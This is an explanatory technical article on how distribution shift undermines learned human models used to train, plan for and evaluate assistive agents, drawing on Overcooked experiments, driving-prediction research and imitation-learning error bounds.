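# Distribution Shift in the Learned Human Models That Assistive Agents Rely On

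## What is a learned model of a person, and what does an assistant use it for?

An assistive agent, or assistant, is a program that acts alongside a person and works toward the person's goal. It may be a household robot, a chat program or the second player in a cooperative video game. To help well, it needs to estimate what the person will do next. Developers often get this estimate from a *learned human model*, a program they fit to recordings of people doing the task. They use the model as a stand-in for people while they build and test the assistant. Given a situation, the model outputs how likely a person is to take each possible action.

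The recordings cover only the situations that people reached while being recorded. An assistant changes the situations people face and can bring them into ones for which the model has no data. Researchers call this mismatch between training data and use *distribution shift*. How much harm it does depends on how developers build and use the model.

### The cooking game

Much of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small grid of tiles. At each timestep a cook can move up, down, left or right, stand still, or interact with the tile in front. The cooks put three onions into a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, put the soup on a plate and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery adds 20 points to their shared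 score. Onions and plates never run out, so the cooks are limited only by time and floor space. In one floor plan the cooks keep bumping into each other, and in another neither can deliver a soup alone. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers that have used the game to study how agents work with unfamiliar partners, in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*.

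### States, policies and a shared score

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. In the kitchen, it includes where each cook stands and faces, what each one holds, and what the pots and counters contain. An *action* is one of the six moves. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of every action in every state. A person also has a policy in this sense, although nobody can write it down, and a learned human model is an estimate of it.

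At each timestep the person and the assistant both act, the state changes, and both receive the same reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described this as a two-player game with identical payoffs, in which the person knows the goal and the robot at first does not. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, who trained an assistant for a building game based on Minecraft, score a pair of policies by the total reward it can be expected to earn:

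$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T \,\right].$$

Here $\pi_H$ is the person's policy, $\pi_R$ is the assistant's, $T$ is the number of timesteps, and $r_t$ is the reward both receive at timestep $t$. The reward depends on the state, both actions and the goal $\theta$, such as the house the person wants to build. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count a little less, and the expectation averages over chance. The whole expression is the *joint return*. In the kitchen both cooks know the goal, so with $\gamma = 1$ the joint return is the expected score.

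The same two policies determine how often each state comes up. That frequency is the *state distribution*:

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi_H, \pi_R).$$

The states that come up in a game depend on both players' policies. A cook whose partner passes onions across a counter will encounter different states than if the partner carried them around it, even if the cook's own habits stay the same.

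When the assistant does not know the person's goal, it also needs a model of the person to infer the goal from what they do. In a toy example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, so they would make two paperclips if they were working alone. If they do so here, a robot that starts with no knowledge of the preference and reads the choice as ordinary solo behavior will make 90 paperclips. Those are worth 46.8 to the person, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. The person does better by making one of each as a signal, which gives up 0.04 in value and would be pointless without the robot. So a model learned from people working alone can be wrong about the same people once they have help.

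### Copying a person from recordings

The usual way to estimate a person's policy is *behavior cloning*, which trains a classifier to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. Carroll and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and recorded about 16 games between pairs of people for each floor plan, some 18,000 timesteps. They discarded games that scored roughly below what one person could manage alone, so the data contain little very bad play. They split each remaining game into two single-player records, so every timestep yields two training examples, each consisting of a state and the action that one cook took in it.

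Next they described each state by 64 hand-chosen numbers, such as the relative position of the nearest onion, the nearest pot and the other player. With so few recordings, they hoped that a compact description would help the model generalize. A small neural network turns the 64 numbers into six probabilities, one per action. Training adjusts the network to lower the *cross-entropy loss*,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat{\pi}_H(a_i \mid s_i),$$

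where $(s_i, a_i)$ is the $i$-th recorded pair and $\hat{\pi}_H$ is the model. If a cook picked up an onion and the model gave that action probability 0.5, the example adds $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$ to the sum; at probability 0.05 it adds about 3.0. Guessing evenly among the six actions costs $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ each time. The loss punishes confident mistakes so heavily that Carroll and colleagues, when they compared different predictors of human play, had to set a floor of 0.001 under the probabilities to keep the numbers from overflowing.

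The sum runs over recorded states only. Whatever the network outputs for a state that no recorded player reached, the loss stays the same.

Behavior cloning works well compared with the older approach of assuming that people act optimally, at least in situations like those in its training data. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people, half of the sessions with an experienced player as helper, and fitted a cloned model to all 18. Its cross-entropy on the actions of people building alone was 1.89, while a model trained by reinforcement learning to build houses efficiently scored 12.23. The game has more than 20,000 possible actions, and guessing uniformly among 20,000 would score about 9.9 (assuming natural logarithms, the usual convention). The efficient builder therefore predicted people's actions worse than uniform guessing would, because it confidently predicted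 actions they did not take.

### Training against the copy

Once a developer has a model, the simplest use for it is as a *training partner*. The developer freezes the model and puts it into the simulator in the person's place. The assistant chooses an action, the model supplies the human action, and the game moves on. From the assistant's side there is now only one decision-maker, in a world with the transition rule

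$$P(s' \mid s, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \hat{\pi}_H(a^H \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R),$$

where $T$ gives the probability of the next state for each pair of actions. The imitation person has become part of the kitchen, on a par with the pot's cooking timer. Reinforcement learning, which makes actions more frequent when they lead to higher reward, can then search for the assistant policy that maximizes $J(\hat{\pi}_H, \pi_R)$. That policy is the *best response* to the model. If the goal is hidden, the assistant still faces a single-agent problem, but one in which it has to act under uncertainty about $\theta$.

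Training an assistant with a human model is popular because reinforcement learning needs far more play than people can provide. On most floor plans, Carroll and colleagues ran three to seven million timesteps before the human model became the assistant's only partner, compared with 18,000 timesteps of recorded human play. But the resulting assistant is a best response to $\hat{\pi}_H$, and to the person only to the extent that the model and the person act alike in the states that matter.

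A human model can also serve as a *predictor inside a planner*. A planner simulates sequences of moves and picks the most promising one, so it needs a prediction of what the other player would do at each step. The planner of Carroll and colleagues searches through future game states and uses the model's most likely human action at every branch. It ignores less likely actions because including them would have made the search too slow. Laidlaw and colleagues built the prediction into the assistant's own neural network, which has one output for the person's next action and another for the hidden goal, and a tree search uses both. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2026 paper on agents that predict their partner's behavior, gives a kitchen example in which an agent that predicts the human will deliver a finished soup can fetch onions for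 the next pot.

The remaining use is testing. A *proxy human* is a learned model that stands in for people when a developer evaluates an assistant. Carroll and colleagues split their recordings at random into two sets and cloned a model from each, then trained the assistant with one model and tested it with the other. They picked the pair by hand from several training runs so that the proxy played slightly better than the training partner, as they expected a real person to do. The two models still shared a method, a set of input features and a pool of players, and Carroll and colleagues concede that the training model is probably closer to the proxy than to a real human. A good score with such a proxy is therefore weaker evidence than a good score with people.

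Proxies remain standard practice. Zhang and colleagues tested their agents with cloned models and then with 73 human participants, and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports both kinds of test. HumanCompatibleAI's *Overcooked-AI*, the software package for the game, provides public recordings of human pairs, so a proxy takes very little effort to make. Developers of chat assistants do something similar when they have a language model write the user's messages.

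### Self-play, and why a partner differs from an opponent

An assistant can also learn without human data or a model of a person. In *self-play*, an agent trains with copies of itself, aiming to find the policy $\arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \pi)$. Self-play has produced programs that beat human experts at the competitive games Go and StarCraft without playing against people during training.

An assistant can train with both copies of itself and a human model. Carroll and colleagues found that on most floor plans, an assistant trained from the start with a competent human model never learned to cook properly, because the human model collected the reward on its own. They instead began with self-play and gradually replaced the copies with the human model.

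Self-play agents also face a distribution shift when they play with a person, and Carroll and colleagues use two game trees to explain why this does little damage in competition. In each tree, the agent chooses left or right, and then the human does. In the competitive tree, the human wants the agent's payoff to be as low as possible. The agent goes right, where it gets at least 3, because a good opponent would leave it with less on the left. If the human then makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, both players want the same high payoff. The agent goes left, where both get 8 if the human makes the matching move and 1, the lowest payoff in the tree, if the human makes the other move.

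The reasoning carries over to larger games. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an optimal strategy guarantees a player at least a certain value, even if the opponent plays unexpectedly. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) lists this guarantee among the reasons such games are easy to analyze. In a cooperative game, by contrast, if self-play has found the best possible pair of policies, its score is the maximum of $J$ over all pairs, so replacing one copy with a person can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

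The competitive guarantee applies to optimal strategies, which self-play does not always reach. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) points out that simple self-play with a single network can circle endlessly around the solution of a zero-sum game when that solution requires players to randomize. The successful Go programs combined self-play with search.

Cooperative games also often have several equally good solutions that are incompatible with each other. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) give the example of self-driving cars that train together in simulation. The cars may learn to avoid each other perfectly but still drive on the wrong side of the road for the society they will join. A human model gives the assistant information about which side people use.

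Researchers dispute how much of the trouble in the cooking game comes from such conventions. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained agents in pure self-play but started their games from a wider range of states. The gap between the agents' scores with copies of themselves and with strangers fell from 61 points to 8 on one floor plan and from 104 to 44 on another, but only from 118 to 71 on the one where it had been largest. They argue that the agents had mostly failed because a stranger's slightly different timing or route led to states the agents had never practiced. The strangers were other AI agents, so the finding may not hold for people. If it does, part of what a human model contributes in training is the variety of states it produces, and a model could be useful for that reason even where it imitates people poorly.

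## Why does an assistant bring people into situations its model has never seen?

In the experiments of Gessler and colleagues, an agent ran into unfamiliar states because its partner was new. People who start working with an assistant also have a new partner. To see what that changes, let $p_t(s)$ be the probability that the game is in state $s$ at timestep $t$. One timestep later,

$$p_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s} p_t(s) \sum_{a^H,\, a^R} \pi_H(a^H \mid s)\, \pi_R(a^R \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R),$$

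and the state distribution $d(s)$ is the average of $p_t(s)$ over the game. Both policies are factors in the sum. If a developer replaces the partner's policy $\pi_R$, the probabilities of later states change, even if the person's policy $\pi_H$ is the same as before in every state.

Suppose a kitchen counter is either clear or has an onion on it, and a person picks up any onion there with probability 0.7 per timestep, whoever put it there. Their usual human partner prefers to carry onions around the counter and leaves one on a clear counter with probability 0.0035 per timestep. An assistant that has learned to pass onions across does so with probability 0.3. If the partner leaves onions with probability $q$, the share of time with an onion on the counter settles at $q/(q+0.7)$, which is 0.5% with the human partner and 30% with the assistant. The person's habits are the same in both games,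 but they face an onion on the counter 60 times as often with the assistant.

### What happens to a measured error rate

Now suppose a developer clones a model of this person from games with the human partner. The model predicts the wrong action in 2% of cases when the counter is clear. When there is an onion on it, a situation with few examples, the model is wrong in 60% of cases. On the recorded games, the developer measures an error of

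$$0.995 \times 0.02 + 0.005 \times 0.60 = 2.29\%.$$

With the assistant as partner, the same model has an error of

$$0.70 \times 0.02 + 0.30 \times 0.60 = 19.4\%.$$

The model and the person are the same in both lines. Only the weights on the two situations have changed.

The developer would have trouble noticing the weak spot beforehand. Carroll and colleagues held back 15% of the examples to check each of their cloned models, or about 2,700 examples per model. If 0.5% of those came from the rare situation, there would be 13 or 14 of them, and they would account for about eight of the model's 62 errors. A model that was always right about onions on the counter would still have a measured error of 1.99%, only 0.3 points lower.

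A low measured error also does not put a useful limit on the error in use. If the assistant makes no state more than $C$ times as common as it was in the recordings, the error can grow at most $C$-fold. In the onion example $C$ is 60, and 60 times 2.29% is more than 100%, so this limit rules nothing out. If the assistant brings about a state that never occurred in the recordings, no finite $C$ exists.

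These numbers are invented, and real shifts can be much milder. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a model only on people building alone, to imitate what they did. Its cross-entropy was 2.11 on people building alone and 2.15 on people building with a helper, so the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to people's actual actions fell from about 12.1% to 11.6%. A model trained only on the sessions with a helper did slightly better on those sessions, at 2.06.

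That gap is small, but the test was also easy. The helper was a human player whose moves nobody had optimized against a model, and there were few sessions. An average over all actions also gives rare situations very little weight, as the onion example shows. When Laidlaw and colleagues combined the solo model with a search for good building moves, the gap between the two conditions was larger, 2.18 against 2.37.

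### When the person changes too

The onion example assumed a person with fixed habits. A learned human model can also fail because people change their habits when they have an assistant, or because the assistant's users are not the people in the recordings.

| What changes | In symbols | Example in the kitchen | Would a perfect copy of the recorded people still be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situations | $d$ changes, $\pi_H$ does not | Onions often lie on the counter | Yes |
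| The person's behavior | $\pi_H$ depends on $\pi_R$ | The person learns to stay out of the assistant's usual route | No |
| The people | A different $\pi_H$ | A beginner plays, but the recordings are of competent players | No |

An assistant can itself lead people into new situations and change how they behave. A change in which people are being modeled can happen without an assistant. For example, a model of competent players will misjudge beginners even if they play with another person.

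Carroll and colleagues saw people's behavior change within a single game. On their smallest floor plan, agents from self-play always carried soup to the serving area by the same route, even when a person stood in the way. People noticed this and kept clear. The cloned model does not adapt, so an assistant that trains with it never gets to use people's ability to adapt. The participants also knew that their partner was an AI agent, and many games went badly because some participants hardly tried to cook and mainly watched the agent or got in its way. Carroll and colleagues suspected that they were trying to make the agent fail. They removed 41 games, made up of these and some that were simply broken. Recordings of two people cooking together are unlikely to contain much of this behavior.

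Help can also change what people are trying to do. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) give the example of a busy person who always makes a quick breakfast of scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. If a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person may have time to make a vegetable omelet instead. Write $g_0$ for the goals in the recordings, $G(\pi_R)$ for the goals people adopt when they live with robot policy $\pi_R$, and $V$ for the value the two produce together. A developer who works from recordings looks for the policy that maximizes $V(\pi_R, g_0)$, which can be called $\pi_{\text{off}}$. What matters in use is $V(\pi_R, G(\pi_R))$, and

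$$\max_{\pi_R} V(\pi_R, G(\pi_R)) \;\ge\; V(\pi_{\text{off}}, G(\pi_{\text{off}})).$$

The inequality always holds because $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is one of the policies that the maximum covers. Patel and Chernova argue that the left side is strictly larger when people take up goals that another policy would serve better than $\pi_{\text{off}}$. The person in the example is better off than before, since they chose the omelet over the old breakfast, but the robot can't help with omelets. Patel and Chernova's experiments did not test this argument, because the simulated residents could do a planned task earlier but could not take up a new one. They leave the study of real people's goals to future work.

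Some changes in people's behavior last after the assistance ends. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of these lasting effects. In one, medical trainees who had received advice from a biased system later repeated its bias in unaided decisions, although they were slightly more accurate on the cases that the system had got right. An observational study of colonoscopy found that doctors who had used AI routinely detected fewer adenomas, a kind of growth in the bowel, when they worked without it. The effects can also be good. In another study, people who practiced writing with AI support wrote better without it afterwards.

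Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues warn that a drop in performance after a tool disappears may mean only that the person has lost a useful tool. Comparing the same person before and after is not enough to settle this, because people change with practice anyway, so researchers need a comparison with people who had a different history. For developers of human models, this means that recordings made before an assistant's release can go out of date, and that removing the assistant may not bring back the recorded behavior.

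Whether a person has changed their behavior or is only responding to a new situation depends partly on what counts as a state. If the state includes everything that has happened in the game so far, a person who learns the agent's route has not changed their policy. They follow a rule such as "after several collisions, step aside", and the collisions are the new situation. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a cloned model with a memory of the session predicted people better than one given only the present state. But recordings made without the assistant contain no histories of playing with it, so even a model with memory can only guess how people will respond to those histories.

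### What recordings reveal about people's responses

Even in familiar states, recordings can mislead a developer about how people will respond. For example, two cooks might share two pots, with the leader picking one at random and the follower watching and taking the other. In the recordings, the leader is at the right pot whenever the follower is at the left one, so a model fitted to them could predict that going left will send the leader right. An assistant that replaces the follower and goes left based on this prediction, without watching, will find the leader already there half the time. The recordings contain no game in which the follower went left regardless of what the leader did, so they cannot show what the leader does in that case.

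Researchers have studied the same mistake in automated driving. To plan a maneuver, a self-driving car's software has to predict how other drivers will react to it. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) addresses the question "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" by training a model to predict one road user's path given another's future path. The future paths used in training come from recorded traffic, where each driver was already reacting to the others.

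Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, argue that a planner should not rely on a model that treats the plan as an observation. Their example is a car that plans to push its way into a roundabout. In recorded traffic, a driver who enters has usually seen the other car slow down, so entering and yielding occur together. In their illustration, such a model gives a probability of 1 that the other driver yields, but the true probability is 0.7 if the car drives in regardless.

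The difference can be written out. Let $x_t$ be the positions and speeds of both cars at time $t$, with $H$ for the human-driven car and $R$ for the robot car, and let $\hat{x}^R$ be the robot car's plan. If the model treats the plan as something it has observed, the probability of a human path is

$$P(x^H \mid \hat{x}^R) \;\propto\; \prod_t P(x^H_{t+1} \mid x_t)\; P(\hat{x}^R_{t+1} \mid x_t).$$

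If the robot car carries out the plan whatever happens, the probability is

$$P(x^H \mid \mathrm{do}(\hat{x}^R)) \;=\; \prod_t P(x^H_{t+1} \mid x_t).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ comes from the theory of causality and means that someone sets a value from outside. The extra factor in the first formula is the probability that a recorded driver would have made the planned move in that situation. Recorded drivers push ahead mostly when the other car is giving way, so this factor adds weight to outcomes in which the other car gives way.

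Tang and colleagues tested the difference in a simulation where two cars head for the same crossing point from 15 meters away. The human-driven car starts at 8 meters per second and the robot car at 5, so the human would arrive first and has the right of way. The robot car accelerates hard to 10 meters per second anyway. The conditional prediction was that the human always yields and the cars never collide. In 10,000 simulated trials of the plan, the human sometimes did not yield, and when they did, they began to brake much later than predicted. The prediction used the exact rules that governed the simulated driver, so the error came from conditioning on the plan as if it were recorded behavior, not from a poor model of driving.

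Researchers cannot replay recorded traffic with a different plan, so Tang and colleagues indirectly tested Trajectron++, then a leading prediction model, which receives the automated car's path for the next six seconds as input. A driver cannot react now to what another car will do four seconds later. The researchers split the path into three two-second parts and measured how much each part helped the model predict other cars during the first two seconds. The later parts should have contributed nothing, but each reduced the error in final position by about a third as much as the first part did. When they blocked the input channel that carried this information, the contribution of the later parts fell to almost zero.

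They also argue that a model with this flaw will always score better on recorded data, because the recordings contain the same correlations. Their results support this on one of three measures. Knowing the automated car's path improved the model's likelihood score by 13.4% with the flaw and by 4.8% without it, but the flaw made almost no difference on the two measures of distance.

Later work has kept the distinction. *MotionLM* (2023), which generates the movements of several road users step by step, compared predictions that could use another driver's future movements with predictions that could not. Those that used the future movements missed the true path slightly less often (13.4% of the time against 13.8%), but they can get cause and effect backwards. When one car follows another, for example, the model may fail to capture that the lead car's braking makes the other brake. *Conditional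 Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) places a learned driver model in a simulator, moves the automated car along its plan, and predicts how the surrounding cars respond at each step.

Developers run a cloned cook one step at a time, so it cannot react to moves the assistant has not made yet. But if the recordings leave out something that both cooks reacted to, the model can still predict that one cook's move will lead to the other's when the two were only correlated. For example, two people sitting side by side might agree aloud on who takes which pot. If the recordings hold only positions and actions, the model can learn that a partner's step to the left predicts the person's step to the right, when the conversation caused both. An assistant that steps left in silence would get a different response.

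Getting the causal question right also does not provide data on plans that no recorded driver tried. Tang and colleagues point out that a planner may consider any plan, and that it is generally infeasible to train a model from recordings to be accurate for all of them. They suggest adding a detector for unfamiliar plans to keep the planner from exploiting the model's errors on them.

### A shift for the assistant and a shift for the human model

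Researchers in this field use "distribution shift" for two easily confused problems. The problems affect different programs, and either can occur without the other.

A self-play agent enters unfamiliar states when it first meets people, even if no human model is involved. On one floor plan with two pots, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, while people used both. If a person started filling the bottom pot, the agent would stand and wait for them to deliver a soup from the top one.

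When a developer trains an assistant with a cloned partner, the human model itself can end up in unfamiliar states. The model has to supply a human action in every state the assistant reaches during training, even if no recorded person was ever there. The assistant may therefore get a lot of practice in states where its partner's actions are guesses, before it has worked with any person. Carroll and colleagues note that a cloned human model is prone to distribution shift and that reinforcement learning will exploit it.

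Training with a clone gets the assistant used to a partner who plays more like a person, but the assistant also comes to rely on how the clone acts in states with no data. Starting games from a wider range of states can make this worse. It helped Gessler and colleagues' agents play with strangers, but if the training partner is a clone, the clone has to guess in every new starting state that people never reached. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) suggests taking the starting states from recorded games between people. The clone then has data for at least the start of each game, although the assistant can still lead it into states the data doesn't cover.

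### Why useful help always changes the situation

A developer might hope to avoid all this by building an assistant that leaves people in familiar situations. This works only up to a point, because an assistant that did not change the state distribution at all would be no help. To see why, fix the goal, count the person's latest action as part of the state so that saved effort can earn reward, and let $R(s)$ be the reward in state $s$, between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Let $d_0$ be the state distribution without the assistant and $d_1$ the distribution with it, and let $J_0$ and $J_1$ be the joint returns. With no discounting,

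$$\frac{J_1 - J_0}{T} = \sum_s \big(d_1(s) - d_0(s)\big)\, R(s) \;\le\; R_{\max} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s \big|d_1(s) - d_0(s)\big|.$$

The last factor is the *total variation distance*, the share of time that would have to move to other states to turn one distribution into the other. The gain is zero when this distance is zero.

The minimum shift this implies can be small. If a person delivers two soups in 100 timesteps alone and three with help, the gain is 20 points over 100 timesteps, and the distance must be at least 0.01. The real shift will usually be larger, because the steps that lead to the third soup change as well. The inequality also doesn't require new states, because an assistant could help just by making familiar good situations more common, which a cloned model might handle.

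Much of the help people want goes beyond saving effort. Patel and Chernova write that a robot can be useful by saving effort on something the person would have done anyway, getting something done that would otherwise stay undone, or freeing time for other goals. In the last two cases, the person can end up in situations that never arise when they are alone. On the floor plan where neither cook can deliver a soup alone, a lone cook never sees a delivered soup. Recordings of pairs cover only those situations that human help produces. Carroll and colleagues found that on some floor plans, people scored higher with an assistant trained on a human model than pairs of people did. By the inequality above, the state distribution in those games must have differed from that of the human pairs.

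By the same inequality, keeping the total variation distance below $\delta$ also keeps the gain per timestep below $R_{\max}\,\delta$. A cautious developer can offer help mainly in situations with plenty of data, but that means giving up help elsewhere. New recordings of people working with the assistant would cover the situations it creates, but retraining on them changes the assistant's behavior and therefore the distribution. Knott and colleagues make the general point that designers never have the true distribution in advance, because deploying an agent changes the inputs it receives.

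## How does a small prediction error become a large failure?

In the onion example, each wrong prediction counted as one error and didn't affect the rest of the game. A test on recordings works this way because the next situation comes from the recording, whatever the model predicts. In a simulator, the model takes the person's place, so a wrong action changes the next situation. If the recordings don't cover that situation, the model is more likely to be wrong again. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

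A different problem, *model exploitation*, arises when a developer uses the model to choose a plan for the assistant. Some plans look good only because the model is wrong about how people would respond, and a search for the best-looking plan tends to pick them. An assistant that trains with a learned human partner is exposed to both problems.

### How errors compound

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns from human drivers to stop at yellow lights. A driver who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so the previous action predicts the current one very well, and the car learns to rely on it. If the car then brakes by mistake, its previous action is braking, so it keeps braking.

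The same thing can happen to a model trained to imitate a cook. Suppose a person changes actions once every 20 timesteps on average. A model that always repeats the last action predicts this person's recorded actions correctly 95% of the time, but in a simulator it would repeat one action forever. Memory of the session helped Laidlaw and colleagues' model predict people, but a test on recordings can't rule out such a loop.

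Researchers disagree about how to describe the fault. De Haan and colleagues argued in 2019 that such a model has mistaken the cause of the driver's action. Spencer and colleagues reply that if the model receives everything the driver responded to, no cause is hidden from it, and the fault is ordinary distribution shift, which comes from too little data or too simple a model. They agree that hidden causes, like the spoken agreement between two cooks, would do harm even with unlimited data.

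Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage from compounding can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as follows. Assume that the person's policy $\pi_H$ always picks the same action in the same state. The copy $\hat{\pi}_H$ picks a different action in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that the person reaches. Each timestep costs between 0 and 1, and $K(\pi)$ is the expected total cost over $T$ timesteps. Then

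$$K(\hat{\pi}_H) \;\le\; K(\pi_H) + T^2 \epsilon.$$

To see why, suppose the person and the copy each play the same game with the same random events. They stay in the same state until the copy first picks a different action. Along the person's path, the copy disagrees $T\epsilon$ times on average, so the chance that it disagrees at least once is at most $T\epsilon$. After the first disagreement, the copy can do worse by at most 1 per timestep, or $T$ in all. Its expected total shortfall is therefore at most $T \cdot T\epsilon = T^2\epsilon$.

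The proof needs little more than a limit on the cost of a timestep and the copy's true error rate in the states the person visits. The bound is so pessimistic because the proof does not assume that the copy can recover from a mistake. The proof also assumes that the person's partner stays the same, so an $\epsilon$ measured with human partners does not apply when the partner is an assistant.

The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024), a Harvard course lecture, shows this with a three-state example. The person moves from the starting state to a good one and stays there, earning a point per timestep. The copy usually does the same, but with probability $T\epsilon$ its first step leads to a third state, which the person never visits, and it earns nothing from then on. On the person's path, the copy can make a mistake only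 at the first move, so its average error rate over that path is $\epsilon$.

With $T = 400$ and $\epsilon = 0.01\%$, the copy takes the wrong step in 4% of games and loses 399 points each time, for an average loss of about 16 points per game. The bound $T^2\epsilon$ is also 16. If each mistake lost points only on the timestep when it happened, the average loss would be 0.04 points.

At an error rate of 1%, which would be very good for a model of people, $T^2\epsilon$ comes to 1,600 in a game of 400 timesteps. The total loss in such a game can't exceed 400, so the bound allows the copy to fail completely. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the failure is large but not complete. A program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before, and with the correct previous item as input it would make four mistakes in 400 steps. When it has to use its own previous output,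 each mistake makes all later items wrong until another mistake happens to set them right, and their formula gives an expected total of about 176 mistakes.

### Why recovery matters so much

A simple calculation shows how much depends on getting back to familiar situations. Suppose that in any familiar state the model has a 1% chance per timestep of making a mistake that leads outside the data. The chance that it makes no such mistake in 400 timesteps is $0.99^{400}$, or about 1.8%. If it never finds its way back, the expected number of timesteps off the data, counting from the mistake onward, is

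$$\sum_{t=1}^{400} \left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 303.$$

If the model has a 20% chance per timestep of returning to a familiar state, the share of time it spends in unfamiliar states settles at $0.01/(0.01 + 0.20)$, or about 5%, by the same formula as for the onion on the counter.

| Chance of leaving the data per timestep | Chance of returning per timestep | Expected timesteps off the data, out of 400 |
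|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 303 |
| 0.5% | none | 228 |
| 0.1% | none | 71 |
| 1% | 20% | 19 |

A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes as another but never recovers from them spends nearly four times as long outside the recorded data as the less accurate model, which does recover. A developer who measures only one-step accuracy on recordings would choose the wrong model. Carroll and colleagues' cloned cooks sometimes got stuck in the kitchen, which is close to never recovering.

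Whether the model returns depends partly on the task. In an open kitchen, a cook who takes a wrong step can walk back. A household robot's partner who has already put salt in the coffee can't undo it. Ross and colleagues capture this with a number $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person took over right afterwards. They prove that

$$K(\hat{\pi}_H) \;\le\; K(\pi_H) + u T \epsilon',$$

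where $\epsilon'$ is the copy's error rate in the states that the copy itself reaches. If the person could put things right within a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If a mistake is permanent, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than the first one.

$\epsilon'$ is hard to measure because the recordings show what people did in the states they reached, not what they would have done in the states the copy reaches. To measure it, a developer has to ask people what they would do in those states. Ross and colleagues built a training method on this idea.

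Spencer and colleagues found a middle case that needs only recordings. If the copy makes no state more than $C$ times as common as it was in the recordings, the extra cost is at most the smaller of $TCu\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$. With $T = 400$, $\epsilon = 0.01\%$, $u = 1$ and $C = 60$, as for the onions on the counter, the extra cost is at most 2.4, compared with 16 from $T^2\epsilon$ alone. Spencer and colleagues suspect that this case is common in practice, although it excludes copies that reach states the recorded people never visited.

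### When the length of the task matters less

All of these bounds start from a given error rate and ask what it can do over $T$ timesteps. A theorem that Foster, Block and Misra proved in 2024 starts from a number of recordings instead, and the length of the task drops out. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate it. A developer has $n$ independent recorded games and a list $\Pi$ of candidate models, and picks the candidate with the lowest total cross-entropy, the loss that behavior cloning usually minimizes. If the list contains the person's true policy, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

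$$D^2 \;\le\; \frac{2 \ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates and $D$ is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The distributions are over whole games, so $D$ already includes the effect of compounding errors. For any way of scoring a whole game from 0 to 1, the copy's expected score is at most $D$ below the person's. Unlike the older result, this one also allows the person to act randomly.

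The formula does not include the number of timesteps because longer games also provide more evidence. If a candidate has a flaw that would show up over 400 timesteps, it can show up in every recorded game of that length, and the cross-entropy sums over all of those timesteps. The error per timestep that remains after training therefore shrinks as games get longer, whereas Ross and Bagnell hold it fixed.

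With a million candidates and $\delta = 5\%$, $D$ is at most 0.18 after 1,000 recorded games, so the copy's score is at most 18 points lower on a scale of 100. With 16 games, about what Carroll and colleagues recorded per floor plan, the bound on the squared distance is 2.1, which guarantees nothing because the squared distance can never exceed 2. A neural network has far more than a million possible settings, which weakens the bound further. The copy might still be good with so little data, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

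The theorem also requires that one of the candidates be exactly right. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if none is, and the best candidate has squared distance $\eta^2$ from the person, minimizing cross-entropy over $T$ timesteps can select one with squared distance on the order of $\eta^2 T$, up to a ceiling. If the best candidate's squared distance is 0.001 and the game lasts 400 timesteps, cloning may return one at around 0.4, ignoring constant factors.

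They also prove that in the worst case, no training objective that adds up a separate loss for each timestep can avoid this factor of $T$. A method that compares whole sequences can, but the optimization it requires is impractical. They show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do much better for one simple family of models.

Models of people rarely meet the requirement. Rohatgi and colleagues mention the case where a person acts on the full history but the model receives only the present state. The cloned cooks receive only the present state, so they could not learn to avoid an agent's usual route as people did, and more recordings would not fix that.

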